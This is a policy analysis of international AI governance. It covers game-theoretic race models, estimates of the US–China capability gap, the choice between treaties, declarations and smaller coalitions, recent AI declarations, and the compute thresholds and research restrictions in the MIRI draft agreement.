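Cheating on a careful partner now brings a payoff of 26.2 instead of 37.5, so a state does best by being careful if its partner is careful. It still does best by racing if its partner races, so a state that doubts its partner may race out of fear. Being careful is the better choice only if the state is at least 68% sure that the other will be careful too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the states in it mainly need evidence about each other. Some developers talk as if they were in such a game. In January 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were open to slowing down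 if Chinese firms agreed.

With the other numbers fixed, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 134. A state would be careful even against a fast rival only if the loss were above 990. This threshold is so high because being careful alone lowers the risk only from 25% to 22% and gives up most of the state's chance of winning.

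Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a fuller model of two states that either race or pause. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. As the perceived cost of losing control rises, a forced race gives way to a game of trust and then to a mutual pause. When the states are unequal, the leader may instead pause out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but they concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

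*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race however large the shared catastrophe is, if coming second is bad enough. The same would happen in the two-state example if one state's care did not reduce the risk at all. A state facing a fast rival would then suffer the same expected catastrophe whether or not it took care, so the size of the catastrophe would not affect its decision.

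In all these models, the outcome depends on what governments believe about the danger. If one state expects a catastrophe to bring it a loss of 100 and the other expects a loss of 200, the less worried state races, and the more worried one then does better by racing as well. Persuading a government that the danger is real can therefore partly replace a penalty.

### When a promise holds

In the dilemma, a state that has promised to be careful gains 48.2 − 42.5 = 5.7 by cheating. An agreement can remove the temptation if cheaters risk getting caught. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection, and L the loss if caught. Cheating then brings G − p × L on average, so a self-interested state complies when

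p × L > G

With a gain of 5.7 and a loss of 20, the chance of detection must exceed 5.7 ÷ 20 = 28.5%. If the loss is only 10, it must exceed 57%. If the loss is below 5.7, even certain detection would not deter a violation. A regime can therefore make up for weak inspection with heavier penalties, or for lighter penalties with stronger inspection, but only within limits.

The gain from speeding up also depends on what the other side is doing. A careful state that believes its rival is already cheating would get 12.5 by speeding up instead of −14.2, a gain of 26.7. A loss of 20 would not deter it, even if detection were certain. Early evidence that the others are complying therefore reduces the punishment needed to deter cheating.

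### How far ahead the United States is

A country with a long lead can slow down for a while without losing first place. Most estimates put the best US models roughly six to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In September, Western experts generally put the gap at around six months (Volz and Metz, 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*). In late November, Ahmed reported that it might grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

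Other estimates are much smaller. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from Asia Society, puts the gap at two to three months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University AI Index finding that the two countries' top models were 2.7% apart in performance, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These percentages are hard to convert into time. A gap of 3% takes six months to close if the best score rises by 0.5% a month, but only two months if it rises by 1.5%.

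The size of the gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, beat leading US models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. Even on a single test, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. Comparing it with the next American model above or below it makes the gap look too long or too short, so the blogger prefers to fit smooth trend lines.

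A rough formula translates a lead into the time a country could spend slowing down on its own:

months until the rival draws level = lead ÷ (rival's speed − own speed)

With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop AI development completely for seven months, or continue at half the normal pace for 14, before China caught up. If the Asia Society's estimate is right, China would catch up after a complete stop of two to three months.

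This assumes that China would keep its pace, which it might not. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. If a US stop cut China's speed to 0.7 of its current rate, the seven-month lead would last ten months. They consider distillation especially important because it may have a large effect and also be fixable. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on it, so any forecast of the effects of a one-sided slowdown is uncertain.

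Other countries could join the race as well. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months. A country that obtained enough chips might therefore have the hardware within a year, though it would also need people who could use it.

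On these figures, the United States could manage a pause of a few months on its own, for example to fix a safety problem. A halt lasting years, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would require China to stop too.

### The case for acting alone

Many harms from AI don't cross borders. If a bank's AI system rejects loan applicants because of their race, the country where the bank operates can forbid the practice, investigate it and compensate the victims. The law works even if no other country passes one. National rules are also quicker to make and easier to correct than treaties.

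A country or bloc with a large market can also influence developers abroad. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models apply to foreign companies that offer their models there. A developer may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to maintain separate versions, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The effect is strongest for requirements that are expensive to vary by country, such as how a company tests a model before release. It is weaker when a company can switch off a feature for one region or leave the market. This influence does not extend to a foreign government that builds AI for its own military.

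Domestic law could also do much to slow the commercial race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A US law on testing would cover most frontier developers outside China, so American companies could no longer use one another as a reason to hurry, though they could still point to Chinese competitors.

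Amodei suggested in an interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe, with export controls on chips to protect it. The current lead is about seven months, and a quarter of that is less than two months. Amodei conceded that the plan might be futile. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it, but it competes with Chinese developers and so stands to gain from the controls it recommends.

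Some writers reject the idea that winning an AI race would be decisive. The Asia Society analysis describes advanced AI as an evolving ecosystem that competitors will copy, rather than a decisive weapon, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

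The need for a treaty in the two-state example depends on this dispute. If the losing state also benefits from the winner's AI, losing is worth more than 0. With the harm from a catastrophe still set at 100, a state no longer gains by cheating on a careful partner once losing is worth more than about 14. If losing is worth more than about 82, each state does best by being careful whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty. Critics of the race framing therefore have an argument for national action, provided that governments come to share their view, because a government that believes the winner takes everything will race even if it is wrong.

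### Which risks one country can reduce

International rules add most where a country that restrains its own developers remains exposed to everyone else's.

| Risk | Effect of one country's restraint | What other countries would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair or unsafe AI products sold locally | Large, since the country can regulate the seller | Little, beyond help with foreign sellers |
| Corner-cutting among a country's own developers | Large, if the law covers all of them | Keep foreign competition from undermining the law |
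| Theft of a model's weights | Large for models held in the country | Protect the models they hold |
| Criminal use of open-weight models | Temporary, until a foreign developer releases a similar model | Restrict the release of equally dangerous models |
| Loss of control over a very capable AI | Partial, since a foreign project could cause the same disaster | Accept similar limits on their own projects |
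| A military race in AI | Small, and restraint may leave the country weaker | Accept limits that each side can check |

These answers depend on how much of the industry a country hosts. Restraint by the United States would halt most of the world's frontier projects for a time. A country with no frontier developer has no such projects to halt. It can regulate the products its people use, but it cannot on its own prevent an accident in an American or Chinese data center, so it has a strong interest in international rules even if its domestic law is excellent.

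When developers withhold a model, they mostly delay access to its capabilities, because open-weight models catch up. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes a UK AISI analysis that found that two leading Chinese open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reported that UK AISI also warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." If American developers hold back a model that is good at finding software flaws, defenders may have about half a year to repair the flaws before anyone can download a comparable model.

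## Choosing between a treaty, a declaration and a smaller coalition

If a government cannot protect its people by restraining only its own developers, it needs commitments from other governments. It can seek them through a treaty open to all states, a political declaration, or an agreement among the few states that host most frontier AI. The choice affects how soon the commitments take effect, which governments make them, and what a government risks by breaking them.

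### How a treaty comes to bind

Diplomats negotiate a treaty's text, and governments then sign it. Signing usually only announces an intention to join, although international law forbids signatories from undermining the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state commits itself by ratifying the treaty, formally confirming its consent once it has any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that approval is a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The treaty usually enters into force after a set number of states have ratified it. States that never join have no duties under it.

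A treaty normally binds governments and not companies, so the last step is to pass domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998.

| Treaty | Negotiation | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 3 years | 20 months |
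| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987), between the United States and the Soviet Union | About 6 years, with a break | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | About 12 years | 51 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | About 2.5 years | Still not in force after 30 years |

Delays like these are a particular problem for AI. Epoch AI's finding that the capacity of the largest AI data center doubles every seven months gives a rough measure of what could change while governments ratify:

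growth in capacity = 2^(months of delay ÷ 7)

If the trend continued, capacity would grow about 7-fold in 20 months and about 150-fold in 51 months. A limit based on the hardware available during negotiations could be out of date before it took effect.

The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. A lower requirement avoids such vetoes but may produce a treaty without the states that matter. The Kyoto Protocol took a middle course, requiring ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised states that accounted for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. A similar rule for AI could count computing capacity, but it would be simpler to name the United States and China as required parties, because the hardware is so concentrated that the percentage would be hard to set.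 The United States has 72% of capacity and China about 10%, so any requirement above 28% would give the United States a veto, and only one above 90% would guarantee that China had joined.

Governments can shorten the wait by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced that arrangement in 1995. A US president can also enter some agreements without a Senate vote. The United States joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement this way in under nine months, but it has since left twice.

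### Framework conventions and protocols

Negotiators who cannot yet agree on limits often start with a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets general aims, creates a regular meeting of its members and requires them to report. Specific limits come later in protocols, separate treaties that each member may accept or refuse.

Agreeing on a treaty first and adding limits later worked quickly for the ozone layer. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 with no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits in September 1987, and they were in force by January 1989. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds all of them without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI treaty could similarly put the basic duties in its main text and a compute threshold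 in an annex that members can adjust by vote.

Climate negotiations went much more slowly. Countries signed a framework convention in June 1992, but its first binding emissions limits, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in February 2005, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Substitutes for the main ozone-depleting chemicals were becoming available by the late 1980s, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. A limit on frontier AI may meet similar resistance, since developers have no substitute to sell.

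### How the three forms compare

| | Treaty open to all states | Political declaration | Agreement among a few states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds the states that ratify it | None, though breaking it can damage a reputation | Binding or not, as the members choose |
| Speed | Usually several years | Weeks or months | Months to years, depending on how far the members trust one another |
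| Membership | Can become nearly universal, but important states may stay out | Easy to widen, and companies can sign too | The states with the relevant hardware, expertise or market power |
| Revision | Usually needs new ratifications, unless the treaty has a simpler procedure | Signatories can issue a new text at any time | Fairly easy while the members agree |

A small coalition can set common export rules without a treaty. In 1975, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on conditions for sales. They and several others published guidelines in 1978. The coalition, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has grown to 48 governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but members apply them through their own export laws. It succeeded partly because its members controlled the supply. A coalition on AI would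 have similar leverage if it included the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

Some proposed coalitions have a different purpose. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a plan by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. The members would build advanced AI together so that they depended less on a few foreign companies. This could give them more influence in later negotiations but would not by itself restrain anyone else.

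Declarations tend to attract more governments when they ask for less. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS, 29 signatories endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and 11 endorsed the Seoul statement in 2024. The Paris summit statement of February 2025 had more signatories than either, including China. The United Kingdom refused to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The United States also refused, reportedly because of the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A year later, more than 80 countries sent delegations to the New Delhi summit. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent think tank, titled its newsletter on the resulting declaration *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint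 for AI").

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to challenge AI decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. A conference of the parties reviews how they carry out these duties. The convention has no compute thresholds, inspectors or fines.

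Its exemptions cover much of what a frontier AI regime would need to reach:

- **National security.** Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a highly capable model largely outside its scope.
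- **Private companies.** The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each member may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", so two members could treat the same developer differently.

These exemptions made it easier for governments to sign. They also mean that the convention mostly addresses harm to people from AI systems in use, which a country can often tackle through its own law. The signatories include the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China took no part in the drafting and could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

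The convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force three to four months later. It still had not entered into force by mid-2026, almost two years after it opened for signature. Anyone relying on it would need to check the ratifications on the Council's treaty list, because the longer list of signatories includes governments that have accepted none of its main duties.

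### The Call for Control and the Paris declaration

Governments moved faster with declarations in the autumn of 2026. On September 21, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

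The published list has leaders from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission. It includes Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, France or the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The difference may come from a late signature or counting Finland twice, since both its president and prime minister signed.

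Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and developers together to agree on the Paris declaration. Its commitments range from fairly specific promises to statements of concern.

| Subject | Commitment | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Build a common framework for testing models and managing risk, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and a shared repository | Which tests to use, who runs the repository, and by when |
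| Safety standards | Comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | What to do where no such standard exists |
| Outside testing | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Who decides, and how much evaluators may see |
| Shutdown | Developers build mechanisms to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | What would oblige a developer to use them |
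| Open-weight models | Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards | Any specific precaution |
| Damage across borders | Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility | Who would pay, and which court would decide |
| Incident alerts | Share information and build early-warning systems | Whether to create a cooperation mechanism, which signatories will only explore |
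| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels for reporting systemic risks | What protection each country's law would provide |

The shutdown clause is one of the more useful clauses because it covers training and internal use, which rules about release do not. But developers promise only to have a way to stop a model, not to use it after any particular test result or incident. A shutdown also would not affect copies of the weights that someone else had downloaded or stolen.

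The clause on outside testing has a further qualification in the text on Government.nl, that the evaluation should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives evaluators little access today could continue to do so. The clause is much weaker than the mandatory testing in the Call for Control, although Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain supported both texts. The Paris text also needed the agreement of the companies it covers, which may explain the difference.

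National law determines what the strict wording on safety standards requires. The wording adds pressure where a regulator has already set demanding standards, but developers in a country with no standards have nothing to comply with. The alert clause could help sooner, because an agreed classification of incidents would let a government compare reports from different developers.

Official pages list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last modified on the evening of November 9, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the declaration remains open. The Dutch government's list from the next morning adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for nine countries. It omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies, and names no civil society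 groups. The Dutch list is later and so the better guide, but Sakana AI's status is unclear. The Canadian page also lacks the word "verification", which the Dutch page and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the urgent priorities.

The declaration sets no shared risk limits or deadlines and gives no one the job of checking compliance. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. CeSIA said the declaration "lacks teeth". In September, CeSIA and two other organisations had urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026), but the declaration contains no such limit.

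CeSIA is right that a developer could sign the declaration and continue all its existing projects. The declaration is easier to defend as preparation for enforceable limits, because governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until they can agree on how to measure them, and a common evaluation framework would help them agree. AI Safety Connect, one of CeSIA's partners in the September statement, is on the Canadian list of signatories.

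### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Barbados and the United Nations hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on November 23, 2026. It issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country access to a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

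Giving poorer countries access to chips meets a different need from the Paris declaration. A country without engineers or computing power cannot check a foreign company's safety claims, and it would have little influence over a common testing framework designed by others. Access to chips does not restrain frontier developers, but it could make poorer countries more willing to join a regime that does.

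Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that a Finnish minister linked the summit to the Call for Control.

At the close of the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the request. A year is long enough to agree on a declaration and perhaps on the text of a framework convention, but a broad treaty with binding limits would have to move exceptionally fast to enter into force in that time. The United Nations can create some institutions without a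 treaty, as the General Assembly did with its scientific panel on AI.

### Statistical evidence on treaties

Legal force is worth the delay only if treaties change what governments do. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis.

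Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make treaties in these weaker fields more effective. They also found that successful treaties worked mainly through social pressure and shared norms, rather than through longer-term legal processes.

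The averages are discouraging for an AI treaty, but they are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. A treaty may look effective because the states that joined already planned to behave well, or useless or even harmful because they joined in response to a serious problem. Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters, even when using the same data. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments imposed fewer restrictions on international payments after accepting an International Monetary Fund rule against them. In 2005, Jana von Stein attributed much of that difference to which governments had accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied with another statistical method and still found that the rule had an effect.

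The effects of treaties are also hard to measure because studies usually compare members with non-members, and a successful treaty may have almost no non-members or may change their behavior too. Suppose a treaty leads manufacturers to redesign a product, so that pollution falls by 40% in member states and by 30% elsewhere. Comparing the two groups would put the treaty's effect at 10 percentage points, even if pollution would not have fallen at all without it. A treaty that kept all frontier developers from a dangerous project would also be hard to study, because no one would observe the disaster it prevented.

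The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, since no one assigns enforcement mechanisms to treaties at random. States may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Still, the finding fits the earlier condition that the average loss from cheating must exceed the gain. Trade agreements often meet this condition because a country that cheats can lose access to valuable markets. Most human rights treaties give other governments no comparable way to respond. An AI treaty without penalties would resemble a human rights treaty more than a trade agreement, so Hoffman and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt a proposal that relies on ratification alone.

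### Matching the form to the aim

A declaration is usually enough to start sharing information about incidents. Governments and companies both hold relevant information and can sign the same text, and most participants benefit from hearing about a danger early. The signatories still need a contact point, a common definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting, or each will report what suits it. Domestic law can later make reporting compulsory.

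A smaller coalition suits common testing of AI models, which needs governments with skilled evaluators and enough market power to make developers cooperate. These governments can try methods on real models, revise them every few months and accept one another's results, so developers do not have to repeat the same test in each country. A universal negotiation would be too slow for this work. But the coalition should let other countries take part as they build expertise, because they are unlikely to trust results they cannot check.

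A ban on a kind of training or model, such as the proposed ban on superintelligence, needs a binding treaty with verification and penalties. A state that breaks a declaration risks only its reputation, which it may value less than what it would gain by cheating. The treaty could begin with few members, but they would have to include the United States and China. It would also need terms for other states to join before they built frontier projects of their own.

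Governments can pursue more than one of these forms at once. A coalition could develop tests under a declaration while its members negotiate a treaty, and the treaty could then adopt tests that already work. Governments might use a weak agreement as an excuse to go no further. Negotiators can reduce that risk by ensuring that the first agreement sets a date for the next decision and specifies what each government must have done by then.

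## Deciding what the rules restrict

An agreement to limit AI, whatever its legal form, has to define what it forbids. A rule can restrict the computing power used for training, the capabilities of the resulting model, how people use it, or the research that leads to better models.

| Restriction on | Measurement | Who can measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations that go into training a model, in FLOP | Developers, data center owners, or inspectors with access to the chips | Better algorithms, and computing power that a model uses after training |
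| Capabilities | Test results, such as how much a model helps with a hard task in biology | Skilled evaluators with access to the model | Abilities that no test covers or that the model does not reveal |
| Uses or behavior | What people do with a model, or what it does on its own | Mainly the company that runs it, from its records | Private copies, secret state projects, and accidents during development |
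| Research | The subjects of projects, experiments and publications | Employers, funders, journals and governments | Small groups with ordinary computers, and accidental discoveries |

Limits on use are probably the easiest to agree on, because they don't restrict development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests in the *Summary* of its draft agreement that the United States and China could begin with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such promises are hard to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI models in use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. A limit on use also comes too late if the danger is that a model escapes control before anyone decides to deploy it.

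### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities. They chose training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft agreement sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and estimated total in advance, and uses only approved methods. US and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree |
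| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The draft sets a separate limit on older models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them are open-weight, and nobody can withdraw the copies, so the limit is meant to stop people from greatly improving them.

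A technical body would administer the limits and could grant exemptions, for example for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations. Some exempt projects could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

The ban would apply far below the current frontier. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 940 times as much training compute as the draft allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a model must be to be dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same scale more capable. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

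### What 16 chips can do

The limit on unmonitored chips and the limits on training have to be set together, because an owner with too many unmonitored chips can carry out a prohibited training run in private. The time that run would take is its training compute divided by the chips' combined speed.

Sixteen H100s, each running at 40% of a peak 10¹⁵ operations per second, together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and a faster, less precise number format, which shortens the times to 7.3 days and two years. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but would need years to reach the ban.

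The limit on additional training for older models, 10²³ FLOP, leaves less margin. The same 16 chips would reach it in about six months at the slower rate, or 73 days at the faster one. Someone could therefore download an existing model and train it further than the draft allows without owning enough chips to require monitoring.

Several small groups of chips could also work together. One hundred groups of 16 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if they could share the work without losing speed. The draft's wording closes this gap by treating chips that work together over a network as a single group. The draft also restricts research into training methods that would make this kind of distributed training practical.

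### How other proposals set the number

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI draft with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). Some of these also limit processing speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

| Proposal | Training ban above | Training rules above | Speed ban above | Speed rules above |
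|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The "rules" in the table are monitoring requirements in the MIRI draft and licence requirements in the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre. About 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed would together reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

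A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would keep developers roughly where they are. GPT-6 Astra falls just below that limit, but the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the next generation would probably exceed it. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would instead prevent developers from repeating most of what they have done since 2023.

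The politically realistic compute limit may rise while governments wait. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which was expected to be lowered over time. Two years later, Miotti and colleagues proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. By then, many more companies had models above the old limit and would have resisted it.

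Higher limits are also easier to enforce. A hidden data center with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% utilization, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on very large sites under the higher limit but would have to find much smaller ones under the lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding these smaller sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits are lowered.

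### How quickly a compute limit loses its value

If better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a constant factor each year, then:

years until the lower amount is enough = log(current amount ÷ lower amount) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. After 4.2 years (log(100) ÷ log(3)), it will take 10²² FLOP. Developers could then build it without reporting anything under the MIRI draft, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do the computation in 18 days.

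A violator could finish sooner by waiting. Training on the 16 chips would take five years if it started today. If it started in two years, the training run would be nine times smaller and take about 200 days, so the violator would finish about two and a half years from now.

Scher and colleagues took the factor of three in their draft from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. Most more recent estimates are higher.

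| Source | Yearly factor | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20 (80% interval: 2 to 200) | 1.5 years (10 months to 6.6 years) |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 2 to 6 | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 (80% interval: 2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6 years) |

The estimate of 20 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Scher published a month after the draft. Scher tracked the least training compute any developer had needed to reach a given test score. That minimum fell 16-fold per year at the median across scores, and about 60-fold by a weighted average. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the method was unreliable because its results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000. The commenter still thought 3 was too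 low, and predicted that the compute needed to match one recent Chinese model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

Other methods have similar problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly falls ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold in individual cases, with a median around 10, and called this approach "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the source of the best guess of 10, warns that developers rarely publish their training compute and may tune models to do well on tests.

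Part of the measured progress also comes from distillation. In one early example, a small model kept 97% of a stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the stronger model's training compute. After a halt, people could still distill existing models but would have no stronger new ones to distill. Past rates of progress may therefore overstate how fast a compute limit would become less effective.

Even so, a limit could become much less effective between reviews. The MIRI draft schedules a conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. If it fell tenfold each year, it would fall 1,000-fold. The draft therefore lets the technical body adjust the limits between conferences. The 2023 treaty by Miotti would have required a review at least once a year.

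Governments cannot keep lowering a limit forever, because it would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

### The case for restricting research

To slow this decay, the MIRI draft restricts some research directly. Scher and colleagues describe three dangers. The first is the steady yearly improvement in efficiency. The second is a sudden advance, which would give governments little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. The third is a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, which would bypass the compute limit.

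The draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train models across scattered sites or to evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

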